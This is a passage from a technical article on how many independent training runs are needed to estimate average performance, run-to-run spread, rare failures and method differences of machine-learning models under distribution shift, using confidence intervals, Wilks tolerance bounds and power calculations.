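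Yang and Park's experiment is closer to the question of distribution shift. They crossed ten initializations with ten data orders and pretrained a model for each of the 100 combinations. Initializations that had done well with their original order did no better than others with new orders (correlation −0.12), and the same was true of data orders (0.02). The best original pair scored 41%, but its initialization averaged 15% with other orders and its order averaged 18% with other initializations. Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction between initialization and data order. Because they trained each combination only once, it could also be variation between runs with the same initialization and order. Training the best pair again would show whether its success was repeatable.

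A variance share describes one score in one experiment. It depends on how much the researchers varied each factor, so a wider range of settings would raise the settings' share and lower the seed's, even if the seed's effect in points stayed the same. Shares for ordinary accuracy don't carry over to a shift metric, as the contrast between accuracy and fairness suggests. A share from an experiment that varies one source at a time doesn't show how much the spread would shrink if that source were fixed. In Kim and colleagues' figures, varying only the initial weights can produce 86% of the variance, but fixing them would remove only about 23%.

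Most engineers don't need to measure the effect of each source of randomness separately. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the initial weights, data shuffling or both can change the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models by 2 to 4 points. Someone testing whether a new architecture gains 2 points needs to know only the size of that variation. Each run in such a test should have new values for every source that will vary in use. A crossed design is worth the extra planning only when the engineer wants to know which source to control.

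### Hyperparameters and shift metrics

Much less is known about how randomness in hyperparameter search affects behavior under shift. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the choice of hyperparameters produced about as much variance as the initial weights, but they measured this only on in-distribution data.

The effect could be larger under shift. A search chooses between settings by their validation scores, and many settings score almost equally well. If the procedure is underspecified, settings with similar scores can perform very differently on shifted data, just as different seeds can. This argument is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the whole search several times and running the same stress tests on each resulting model.

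The existing evidence comes from experiments that deliberately changed settings. Yang and Park fine-tuned four pretrained models with different strengths of a penalty that keeps a model's internal representations close to their pretrained state. Without the penalty, the four models scored 10% to 23% on the out-of-distribution test. With it, two improved to between 30% and 40%, while the other two stayed near chance at every strength. A researcher who ran the search on only one of these models could have concluded either that the penalty is very useful or that it does nothing.

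In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, data order remained the dominant source of randomness when batch size, learning rate and network size changed. Applying dropout to 30% of the units during training weakened this dominance a little, lowering the correlation between runs with the same data order from 0.94 to 0.80. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these results are evidence about a stress test, not a new environment.

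Comparing settings with one run each can also produce a winner by luck. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts. He trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds per variant, and scored ten saved copies from each run. He could confidently distinguish the differences between variants from chance on only 7 of 34 metrics. On several others, each seed led to a different best variant.

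An engineer who wants the measured spread to include variation from the hyperparameter search can use a nested design, running several independent searches and then a few fresh training runs with the best settings from each. Five searches of 50 trials, followed by two runs each, would take 260 training runs. If there is only enough compute for one search, the spread of the remaining runs measures variation at the settings it found, but not how results would vary across searches.

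## Runs needed to estimate the average and the spread

Once an engineer has decided what to vary between runs, a usable estimate of the average often takes five to thirty runs, and a good estimate of the spread takes fifty or more.

Only complete, independent runs count toward the sample size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a student who simulates a network once, records a million data packets and uses n = 1,000,000, although the student has observed one experimental unit a million times. Checkpoints saved during one training run raise the same problem. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against using the variation between checkpoints to calculate how many seeds to train.

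### Precision of the average

The 95% confidence interval for the average is

mean ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the n scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is large when n is small, because s is then a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. The table's last two columns give the half-width, in points, for the between-run spreads that Jordan estimated for ImageNet classifiers after removing test-set noise.

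| Runs | t | Half-width in standard deviations | Validation images (spread 0.034) | Sketches (spread 0.257) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | ±0.08 | ±0.64 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | ±0.04 | ±0.32 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | ±0.02 | ±0.18 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 | ±0.01 | ±0.10 |

The fourth and fifth runs are especially valuable because together they halve the half-width. Halving it again takes about 13 runs in total. The table shows typical widths, but a real interval uses the s of the actual runs. With three runs on sketches, s varies so much that the half-width could easily fall anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

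For larger numbers of runs, t is close to 1.96. A half-width of w then takes about

n = (1.96 × σ/w)²

runs, where σ is the true spread, plus about two more to allow for t. The number grows with the variance σ². The spread on sketches is 7.6 times the spread on validation images, so the same precision takes 7.6², or about 57, times as many runs. This factor is uncertain because Jordan's validation figure is. If the true spread there were 0.05 points, the factor would be 26. It is also smaller when the comparison starts from very few runs. Three runs on validation images give ±0.08 points, and about 38 runs on sketches match that, because t falls from 4.30 to 2.03.

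Even so, five runs would estimate the average on sketches to within ±0.32 points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Other shifts need many more runs. Estimating an average to within ±1 point would require three runs for Jordan's sketches, 25 for D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images (a spread of 2.4 points), about 160 for the tissue images from a new hospital (6.4 points) and about 1,100 for McCoy and colleagues' sentences with subject and object swapped (17 points). For the swapped sentences, a typical interval from five runs would be 19% ± 21%. This interval includes impossible scores below zero, a sign that the scores don't follow the bell curve that the t-interval assumes.

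A researcher who already knows the spread from other experiments can put an interval around the result of a single run. *The FID Lottery* found a median spread of 1.3% of the score across 76 combinations of image generator and training length. For a generator with an FID of 15, that gives an interval of ±0.38, nearly four times the 0.1 differences that often separate published methods. The paper recommends 25 seeds to narrow the interval to ±0.1, which is a cautious choice because its formula gives 15 for the median spread. The formula gives 26 for a spread of 1.73%, which one in ten of the combinations exceeded.

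If the spread is unknown, the engineer can start with a small pilot. Suppose five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.257 points and the target is ±0.1. If 0.257 were the true spread, 28 runs would be enough. A classical two-stage method sets the total using the pilot's multiplier of 2.78, which gives (2.78 × 0.257/0.1)², or about 51 runs including the pilot. The extra 23 runs protect against the pilot having underestimated the spread.

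### Precision of the spread

The spread is harder to estimate because a few runs can easily land close together by luck. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with true standard deviation σ. The sum of the squared distances from the mean is (n − 1)s². Divided by σ², it follows the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of n − 1 squared independent draws from a standard bell curve. For five runs, it lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of samples:

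0.484 ≤ 4s²/σ² ≤ 11.14

In the invented table of five runs, the squared distances of the shifted scores added up to 320, so 4s² = 320. Solving for σ² gives a range from 320/11.14 = 28.7 to 320/0.484 = 661. Taking square roots gives a range for σ of 5.4 to 25.7 points. The estimate of 8.9 points could therefore be far too low.

The limits are always fixed multiples of s, which depend only on the number of runs. GraphPad's *The confidence interval of a standard deviation* lists them for sample sizes from 2 to 1,000, and the same formula gives the row for 30:

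| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.28 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.87 × s |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.83 × s |
| 30 | 0.80 × s | 1.34 × s |
| 50 | 0.84 × s | 1.25 × s |
| 100 | 0.88 × s | 1.16 × s |

For larger samples, the standard error of s is about σ/√(2(n − 1)), so s will be within 20% of σ in 95% of samples when 1.96/√(2(n − 1)) = 0.2, which gives n = 49. Getting within 10% takes 193 runs, because halving the error takes about four times as many. These numbers don't depend on the size of the spread, so estimating it to within 20% takes as many runs for a procedure whose runs differ by 0.03 points as for one whose runs differ by 17 points.

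The standard deviation s is also slightly too low on average in small samples. The variance s² is right on average, but taking its square root shrinks high values more than low ones. On average, s is 0.89σ with three runs, 0.94σ with five and 0.97σ with ten. Dividing by these factors removes the bias, but chance usually causes much larger errors in a single estimate. With three runs, s is below σ 63% of the time and below half of σ 22% of the time. The bias matters when a researcher combines many small groups of runs, because averaging their standard deviations preserves it. Averaging the variances and then taking the square root nearly eliminates it.

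### Three runs of a Greek-language model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported an interval of this kind for their Greek model, whose scores across three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The table's multipliers for three runs give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation. The average score was 73.8, with an interval of about 63 to 85.

This uncertainty carries over to any plan that uses the estimate. They calculated that detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each. That number grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 2.3 points would require only 3 runs per recipe, and one of 27.7 points would require about 400. Ginjala and colleagues, who measured the spread with six runs, described their estimates of how many seeds a fairness comparison needs as accurate only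 to an order of magnitude. The chi-square interval supports this, since after six runs the true requirement could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate.

The three Greek runs were still very useful, because they led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to drop five conclusions they had already written down. Even if the spread were only 2.3 points, two runs of the same recipe would often differ by several points, and by more than 6.4 in one comparison in twenty. A 6.3-point difference between single runs of two recipes is therefore weak evidence that one recipe is better. The estimate of the spread comes from one configuration of one model, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that applying it to their other models is an assumption.

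### Heavy tails

The chi-square interval depends heavily on the scores following a bell curve. According to Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, the interval can be extremely inaccurate when data are skewed or heavy-tailed, with more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. The Greek scores, two close together and one far below, give reason to suspect heavy tails.

*Excess kurtosis*, written κ, measures how heavy the tails are:

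κ = (average of (score − μ)⁴)/σ⁴ − 3

It is zero for a bell curve. Because s² is essentially an average of squared distances, its precision depends on how much those squared distances vary. Their variance is the average fourth power minus σ⁴, which equals σ⁴(2 + κ). Averaging over n runs divides this by about n, and the exact formula is

Var(s²) = σ⁴ × (2/(n − 1) + κ/n)

Knopov and Shvai found an excess kurtosis of κ = 5.4 across 1,000 runs of a small CIFAR-10 classifier. With 50 runs, the relative variance of the variance estimate is 0.149 at this κ, compared with 0.041 for a normal distribution (κ = 0). If the results were normally distributed, about 14 runs would give the 0.149 figure. In large samples, κ = 5.4 multiplies the number of runs needed by (2 + 5.4)/2 = 3.7. Estimating the spread to within 20% then takes about 180 runs instead of 49, and to within 10% about 710 instead of 193.

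Knopov and Shvai also tested a standard upper limit on the variance, which should exceed the true variance 80% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. They repeatedly drew two groups of five runs from this collection and calculated the limit each time. It exceeded the true variance only 61% of the time.

A small sample can't reveal whether this problem is present, because the number of runs limits how high the sample's excess kurtosis can be. With five runs the maximum is 0.25, reached when four runs get identical scores and the fifth fails badly. With ten runs it is 5.1, which is less than the true value for the CIFAR-10 classifier. An engineer with a handful of runs therefore has to judge from other experiments whether occasional failures are likely.

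The estimate of the average is less sensitive to kurtosis than the estimate of the spread, because the variance of a mean is σ²/n regardless. Skewed scores can still make a t-interval miss the true average too often in small samples. For instance, if bad runs are rare, most small samples contain none, so their average is too high and their interval is too narrow.

### Bootstrap intervals

The *bootstrap* is a popular alternative that doesn't assume a bell curve. A program draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The method works well when there are enough runs for their scores to resemble the full distribution, but a few runs are rarely enough.

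Resampling three runs with replacement gives 3³ = 27 equally likely draws. One of them, or 3.7%, contains the lowest score three times. Because 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the "95%" interval is the lowest score, and likewise the upper end is the highest. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side of it in one sample out of four, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, the interval still contains the true average only about 85% of the time with five runs and 90% with ten.

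The bootstrap does even worse for the spread. Three of the 27 draws repeat a single score and so have a standard deviation of zero, and no draw can have a wider range than the original scores. For the Greek model, the bootstrap interval would run from 0 to 4.4 points, with an upper limit about equal to the estimate. The chi-square interval reaches 27.7 points because three runs give so little information about the spread.

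Hesterberg (2015), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, likewise notes that bootstrap intervals of this type are less accurate than t-intervals for small samples and more accurate for larger ones. Krishnamachari generally recommends the bootstrap but prefers the t-interval below about eight runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used the bootstrap with four runs per setting and calculated all 256 possible draws. It presents the intervals only as a description of those four runs and lists the individual scores so readers can see whether one run drives the average.

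The accuracy of the interval also depends on what the program resamples. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai where differences between runs dominated, resampling only the test images produced 95% intervals that contained the true difference between two methods about 53% of the time. More runs didn't help, because the calculation ignored the variation between them. Resampling runs as well as images raised coverage to 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight.

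### The convention of three to five runs

Many researchers train three to five runs regardless of how much the results vary. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used three to five seeds per size for models with up to 64 million parameters, and one to three for those with 163 and 431 million. The larger models probably got fewer seeds because they cost more to train, but their results don't necessarily vary less. *WILDS*, by contrast, specifies more runs for its tissue images, where results vary widely between runs.

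Three to five runs are enough to estimate an average when the spread is small compared with the precision required, as with Jordan's sketches. That many runs can also show that the spread is large. If five runs have a standard deviation of 9 points, the true standard deviation is probably at least 5 points, so an engineer should not rely on a single run.

Three training runs are too few to show that the spread is small. If the scores of three runs on night photographs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true standard deviation could still be 3 points. About one time in ten, the standard deviation of three runs is less than a third of the true value. Close agreement between three runs is therefore weak evidence that the next run will behave like them, especially if failures are rare.

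*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trained every model with three seeds and acknowledges that this can rule out a large effect but not a small one. With three runs of each of two models, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 2.3 between-run standard deviations in each direction, so even an effect of two standard deviations might go undetected.

Krishnamachari suggests at least ten runs and calls thirty comfortable. Ten runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.72 standard deviations, but the true spread may be 1.8 times the estimate. Thirty runs are enough for most averages and nearly enough to estimate the spread to within 20–25%, if the tails are not heavy.

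A researcher who has trained a few runs of each of many configurations can pool them to estimate the spread more precisely. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained one configuration of a small language model five times and 15 others twice each. The five runs provide four degrees of freedom and each pair provides one, for a total of 19. Training a single configuration 20 times would provide the same number, which narrows the multipliers to 0.76 and 1.46.

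Pooling assumes that every configuration has the same spread, and two runs of each are too few to confirm this. The assumption is riskier under distribution shift. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for BiT. Pooling the two with equal weight would give 1.8 points, which is too low for ResNet-50 and more than twice the figure for BiT.

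## Runs needed to detect rare bad outcomes

An engineer can know the average and standard deviation of a training procedure's results precisely and still not know whether one run in twenty fails badly, because two procedures can match on both and have very different worst runs.

The 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers that Knopov and Shvai analyzed had an average accuracy of 48.7% and a standard deviation of 1.36 points. If their scores followed a bell curve, the worst of 1,000 would typically be about 4.4 points below the average. The actual worst was 8 points below the median, which would happen less than once in a million runs under a bell curve. The scores had a *skewness* of −1.80, where zero means a symmetric distribution and a negative value means the low scores reach farther out than the high ones. Most of the distribution still looked close to a bell curve. A tenth of the runs scored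 at least 2 points below the median, compared with the 1.7 points expected under a bell curve. Luck with the 10,000 test images can't explain the worst runs, because it would produce a standard deviation of at most half a point.

Those test images came from the same source as the training images. Under distribution shift, runs can split into groups with almost no runs in between.

### Runs that split into groups

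Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. In "the dog can run", these are the same word, so both rules give the same question. Every question in the training data was ambiguous in this way. The rules give different questions for "the dog that can't bark can run", where only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English. The training data also included statements for the model to copy, and their grammar influenced which rule it learned.

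Qin and colleagues made five mixtures of these statements and trained 50 models on each. All runs did equally well on questions like those in training. On the unambiguous sentences, every run whose score settled during training ended at either 0% or 100%, and some mixtures produced both outcomes across seeds. The other runs kept switching between the two rules, so their final score depended on when training stopped.

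Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), using 80 seeds per configuration and several model sizes. The scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. They also trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not.

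In such cases, an average depends on both how many runs succeed and how well the successful ones do. Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per model size on a counting task and found that average accuracy fell over some range of sizes, even though the average among successful runs did not.

All-or-nothing scoring could create such groups artificially, since an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which changes smoothly, and still found two groups. In two of their experiments, they confirmed the split with the dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The distribution of training losses had only one peak, so it did not reveal the split.

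There is less evidence for larger models. To avoid training from scratch, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, replaced the last layers of each with random weights and trained each copy further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some runs scored near 0% on such questions because they didn't answer in the right format, while the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. With the same data, a model three times as large had no such group of failing runs. Both models were tested on a type of question included in their training data, so these results don't measure behavior under distribution shift.

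*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports a similar gap for pretrained image models that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two configurations that generalized best, one or two of five seeds did much worse than the others on all three out-of-distribution test sets. Only the order of the training data differed between these runs. Five runs can't establish that there are two distinct groups, but they show that the usual summary can mislead, because the median in the study's main table stays high even if two of the five runs fail.

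Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes drop the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that this can remove the failures that matter. In one simple test environment, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every attempt, and a trimmed average would ignore them.

### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose a share p of all runs fails. Each run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid it with probability

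(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of runs that fail | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

The table shows the probability of seeing no failures. If a failure affects 5% of runs, a set of ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which about one agent in twenty failed badly. A sample of ten agents contained no failure, and four of the confidence intervals calculated from it missed the true average.

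The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n runs without a failure. It is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. The same calculation applies to the hospital's 300 error-free cases, with patients in place of training runs. After 30 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. The rule overstates the limit when n is small. After ten runs without a failure it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

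*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) tested several ways of training a small language model to imitate a larger one. Some methods collapsed in one of three seeds or two of five, and only two methods never collapsed. But a method that collapses in a third of runs would still have a 13% chance of getting through five without a collapse, so a few successful seeds are weak evidence that a method is safe.

If some runs fail, the upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw one low run among their three Greek models and described this as roughly one run in three. The exact 95% interval for that rate, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, is 1% to 91%.

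Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured failure rates on a larger scale. They fine-tuned nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data and 59 runs for each of the 36 combinations. A run failed if its accuracy, averaged over true and made-up answers, was below 70%. With 2,000 training examples, the 59 runs of RoBERTa-large averaged 88.4%, but almost none scored near that average. Most scored around 97%, while 12 failed, several with scores near the 50% expected from guessing. The estimated failure rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%.

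Showing that a failure rate is below a limit takes more runs the closer the true rate is to that limit. For a limit of 10% and a confidence of 90%, Choi and colleagues calculated that a procedure must have no failures in 22 runs or at most two in 59. A procedure that fails 1% of the time passes the 22-run test with probability 80%. One that fails 5% of the time passes it with probability 32%. Planning 59 runs raises that probability to 43%, and raising it to 80% takes 128 runs. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually approve some bad procedures.

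The definition of failure matters as much as the number of runs. For RoBERTa-base trained on 500 examples, none of 59 runs scored below 50%, but 24 scored below 55% and 46 below 70%. The failure rate also depends on the data, so a lack of failures on one task is weak evidence about another. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on question answering, but when Choi and colleagues retrained it with similar settings on other data, it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. Both the training procedures and the tests changed, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift alone.

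### The worst run as a bound

An engineer may not know in advance which score should count as a failure. In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to use the worst observed score as a bound without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

Let q be the true 5% quantile of the scores, so that each run has a 95% chance of scoring above q. The probability that all n runs score above q is 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 5% for 59 runs. After 59 runs, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the worst observed score is at or below q, which means that at least 95% of all runs the procedure could produce would score at or above that worst score.

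| Share of runs allowed below the bound | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The method requires only that the runs be independent and come from the same procedure. It gives a one-sided *tolerance interval*, a range that contains a stated share of runs with a stated confidence. Like the standard deviation, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink to nothing as more runs are added.

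The method is well established in nuclear safety. Engineers simulate a reactor accident many times with randomly varied inputs and compare the highest result, such as a peak temperature, with the permitted limit. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German safety institute GRS introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s.

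The main weakness of Wilks's bound is that it depends on one extreme run. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that engineers who repeat the whole set of simulations can get a considerably different maximum. On average, 1.7% of future runs will score below the worst of 59, but the share in a single experiment can range from 0.04% to 6%. The bound therefore usually lies well below the 5% quantile, and a second team with 59 new runs may report a very different number for the same procedure.

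Using the second-worst run makes the bound less erratic but takes 93 runs. With 59 to 92 runs, the engineer still has to use the worst one, and the extra runs only raise the confidence, to about 99% at 92 runs. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that these jumps from one rank to the next often make the limits more extreme than necessary. There is little room for a better method, because only limits based on ranked observations, such as the lowest or second-lowest, work for every continuous distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof of this by Herbert Robbins.

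### Bounds that assume a bell curve

If scores follow a bell curve, an engineer can calculate the bound from all the runs instead of relying on the worst one:

bound = mean − k × s

The factor k allows for errors in both the estimated mean and the estimated standard deviation s. To bound the worst 5% with 95% confidence, k is 4.20 with five runs, 2.91 with ten, 2.22 with thirty and 1.645 with unlimited runs. The five invented runs have a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8.9, so the bound is about 28, far below the rough estimate of 51 for the 5% quantile. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* notes that engineers often need tolerance intervals to verify designs, and that documents from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency cover them.

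Assuming a normal distribution saves many runs when the assumption is correct. Suppose scores on night photographs are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2, so the true 5% quantile is 76.7. Wilks's bound from 59 runs would typically be 75.4. The normal bound would typically be the same with about 25 runs, and 74.2 with ten.

Now suppose that only 94% of runs score around 80, while the other 6% fail and score around 40. The true 5% quantile is then close to 40. A sample of ten runs has a 54% chance of containing no failures, and the normal bound is then still about 74. The engineer would be confident that hardly any run scores below 74, even though 6% score around 40.

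More runs don't fix the normal bound. With 59 runs, four of which fail, the mean is 77.3, the standard deviation is 10.3 and the normal bound is 77.3 − 2.03 × 10.3 ≈ 56, which is still much too high. With unlimited runs, the bound would rise to 62, because k shrinks but the scores still aren't normally distributed. For the same 59 runs, Wilks's bound would be the worst run's score, about 38. It would be too high only if all 59 runs avoided the failing group, which has a probability of 2.6%.

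Choi and colleagues' published scores for BERT-base show a milder version of the problem. The 59 runs have a mean of about 96 and a standard deviation of about 3. The worst run scored 79.8, which is therefore Wilks's bound. The normal bound is just under 90, about level with the third-lowest score, so it leaves no safety margin.

Choi and colleagues also tested the popular shortcut of subtracting two standard deviations from the mean, approving a procedure if the result was at least 70%. Of the 36 procedures, 16 passed based on their first five runs, but only 11 passed based on all 59. The additional runs mostly revealed failures that the first five had missed, even though more evidence should make a good procedure easier to approve. Using the larger factor of 4.20 for five runs would have made the rule stricter, but no factor can reliably compensate for failures that don't appear in the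 sample.

A bound that assumes a normal distribution is reasonable when many runs of a similar procedure, on the same kind of shift, have shown no separate group of failures. A handful of new runs can't establish this. If such a group makes up 6% of runs, there is a 21% chance that 25 runs will include none of them.

### Test-set noise in the worst score

The lowest-scoring run is usually better than its score, because a run is more likely to come last if it had bad luck with the test examples. In Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.149 points for observed accuracy and 0.033 points for true accuracy, so the worst of 59 such runs would typically score 0.34 points below average. If both the noise and the true differences are normally distributed, that run's true accuracy would be about 0.02 points below average, because true differences account for only 5% of the variance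 in scores. The run with the lowest true accuracy would be about 0.08 points below average, and would probably be a different run.

Wilks's bound still holds for scores on the same test set. As a lower bound on true scores, it is usually conservative, but it could be too high if the test set happens to be easy.

Testing the worst run on new examples, as Le and Cao did with a second set of images, shows how much of its bad result was luck. Noise from the choice of test examples matters little when failures score far from the other runs. With 500 test examples, this noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so it can't explain the gap between a RoBERTa-large run near 50% and one at 97%. It matters more for runs near the failure threshold, where a few examples can decide whether a run counts as a failure.

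### Several shifts or subgroups

An engineer who tests models at night, in rain and with a new camera may want to know what share of runs fail at least one of these tests. Each run has a single result, pass or fail, so 59 runs without a failure still show that fewer than 5% fail. Choi and colleagues suggest the same approach for groups of people, with a passing threshold for each group.

However, testing on more shifts can make a clean record harder to achieve. If 5% of runs fail on each of five shifts and the failures are independent, 23% of runs fail on at least one. If the same runs fail on every shift, as the weak seeds did in the same-different experiment, only 5% fail. Separate failure rates don't show this overlap, so engineers need to look at each run's results on all shifts together.

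Setting a separate lower limit for each shift takes more runs. Suppose the engineer uses the worst score at night and the worst score in rain as limits, and wants 95% of future runs to be above both. Two different runs may have set these limits. To guarantee the result, at least two of the observed runs, not just one, must fall in the worst 5%. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, pointed out the correct form of Wilks's formula for simulations with several limited outputs. For 95% confidence, it requires:

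| Separate limits | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 124 |
| 5 | 181 |

With only 59 runs, the guaranteed confidence falls to 80% for two limits and 17% for five.

Taking the lowest score over many subgroups also increases the effect of test-set noise. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups, and the test set has 100 examples per group. The noise in each group's score has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the lowest of the ten scores will typically be around 85%, even though the model is equally accurate on all ten groups. More training runs would not remove this gap, but more test examples from each group would shrink it.

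## Runs needed to compare two training methods

Bounds on bad runs describe one training procedure, but researchers more often want to know which of two methods does better on average under shift. Estimating the difference between two averages takes more runs per method than estimating one average to the same precision, because chance affects both averages.

### False positives, power and effect size

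A significance test starts by assuming the *null hypothesis*, which here is that both methods have the same true average. The *p-value* is the probability that, if it were true, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result for two methods that are equally good, and should occur in only 5% of such comparisons. A *false negative* is a failure to detect a real difference. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means a 20% chance of a false negative.

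Power depends on the *effect size*, which is the true difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. Suppose each method has n runs and both have standard deviation σ. The variance of each average is σ²/n, and the two variances add, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Therefore d = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

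n = 2σ²(z_{1−α/2} + z_{power})²/d² ≈ 15.7σ²/d² runs per method

Here α is the accepted false-positive rate, and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* applies the formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99.

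Suppose one method of training Jordan's ImageNet classifiers is truly 0.2 points better than another. On sketches, where the spread is 0.257 points, the formula gives 26 runs per method. On validation images, where the spread is 0.034 points, it gives less than one. The practical minimum is two per method, since one run of each provides no estimate of the spread.

The formula treats σ as known. Using t multipliers instead of 1.96 adds about one run per method in larger experiments (from 26 to 27 on sketches) and matters much more in small ones. The table shows the smallest true difference that an ordinary t-test detects with 80% power.

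| Runs per method | In standard deviations | Validation images (points) | Sketches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.19 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

These spreads exclude test-set noise, but observed scores include it, so the number of runs should be based on the standard deviation of observed scores. For D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs, that standard deviation was about 0.1 points on the same validation images. At that value, detecting a 0.2-point difference would take five runs per method instead of two.

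Comparing failure rates takes more runs than comparing averages. If one method fails in 20% of runs and another in 5%, a researcher needs about 75 runs of each to detect the difference with 80% power. For the yes-or-no verdicts on game-playing agents, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a 10-point gap takes 93 seeds and detecting a 5-point gap takes 369.

### Error rates with few runs

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) trained the same reinforcement-learning program to control a simulated running robot in two groups of five seeds each. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.031), even though both used the same program.

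They had used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean of A − mean of B)/√(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test doesn't assume that both methods' results vary equally across runs. This matters under distribution shift, where one method may be much more stable than the other.

Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests give false positives by taking 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drawing two groups at random, and testing for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, while a test based on bootstrap intervals did so about 10% of the time. The researchers recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05.

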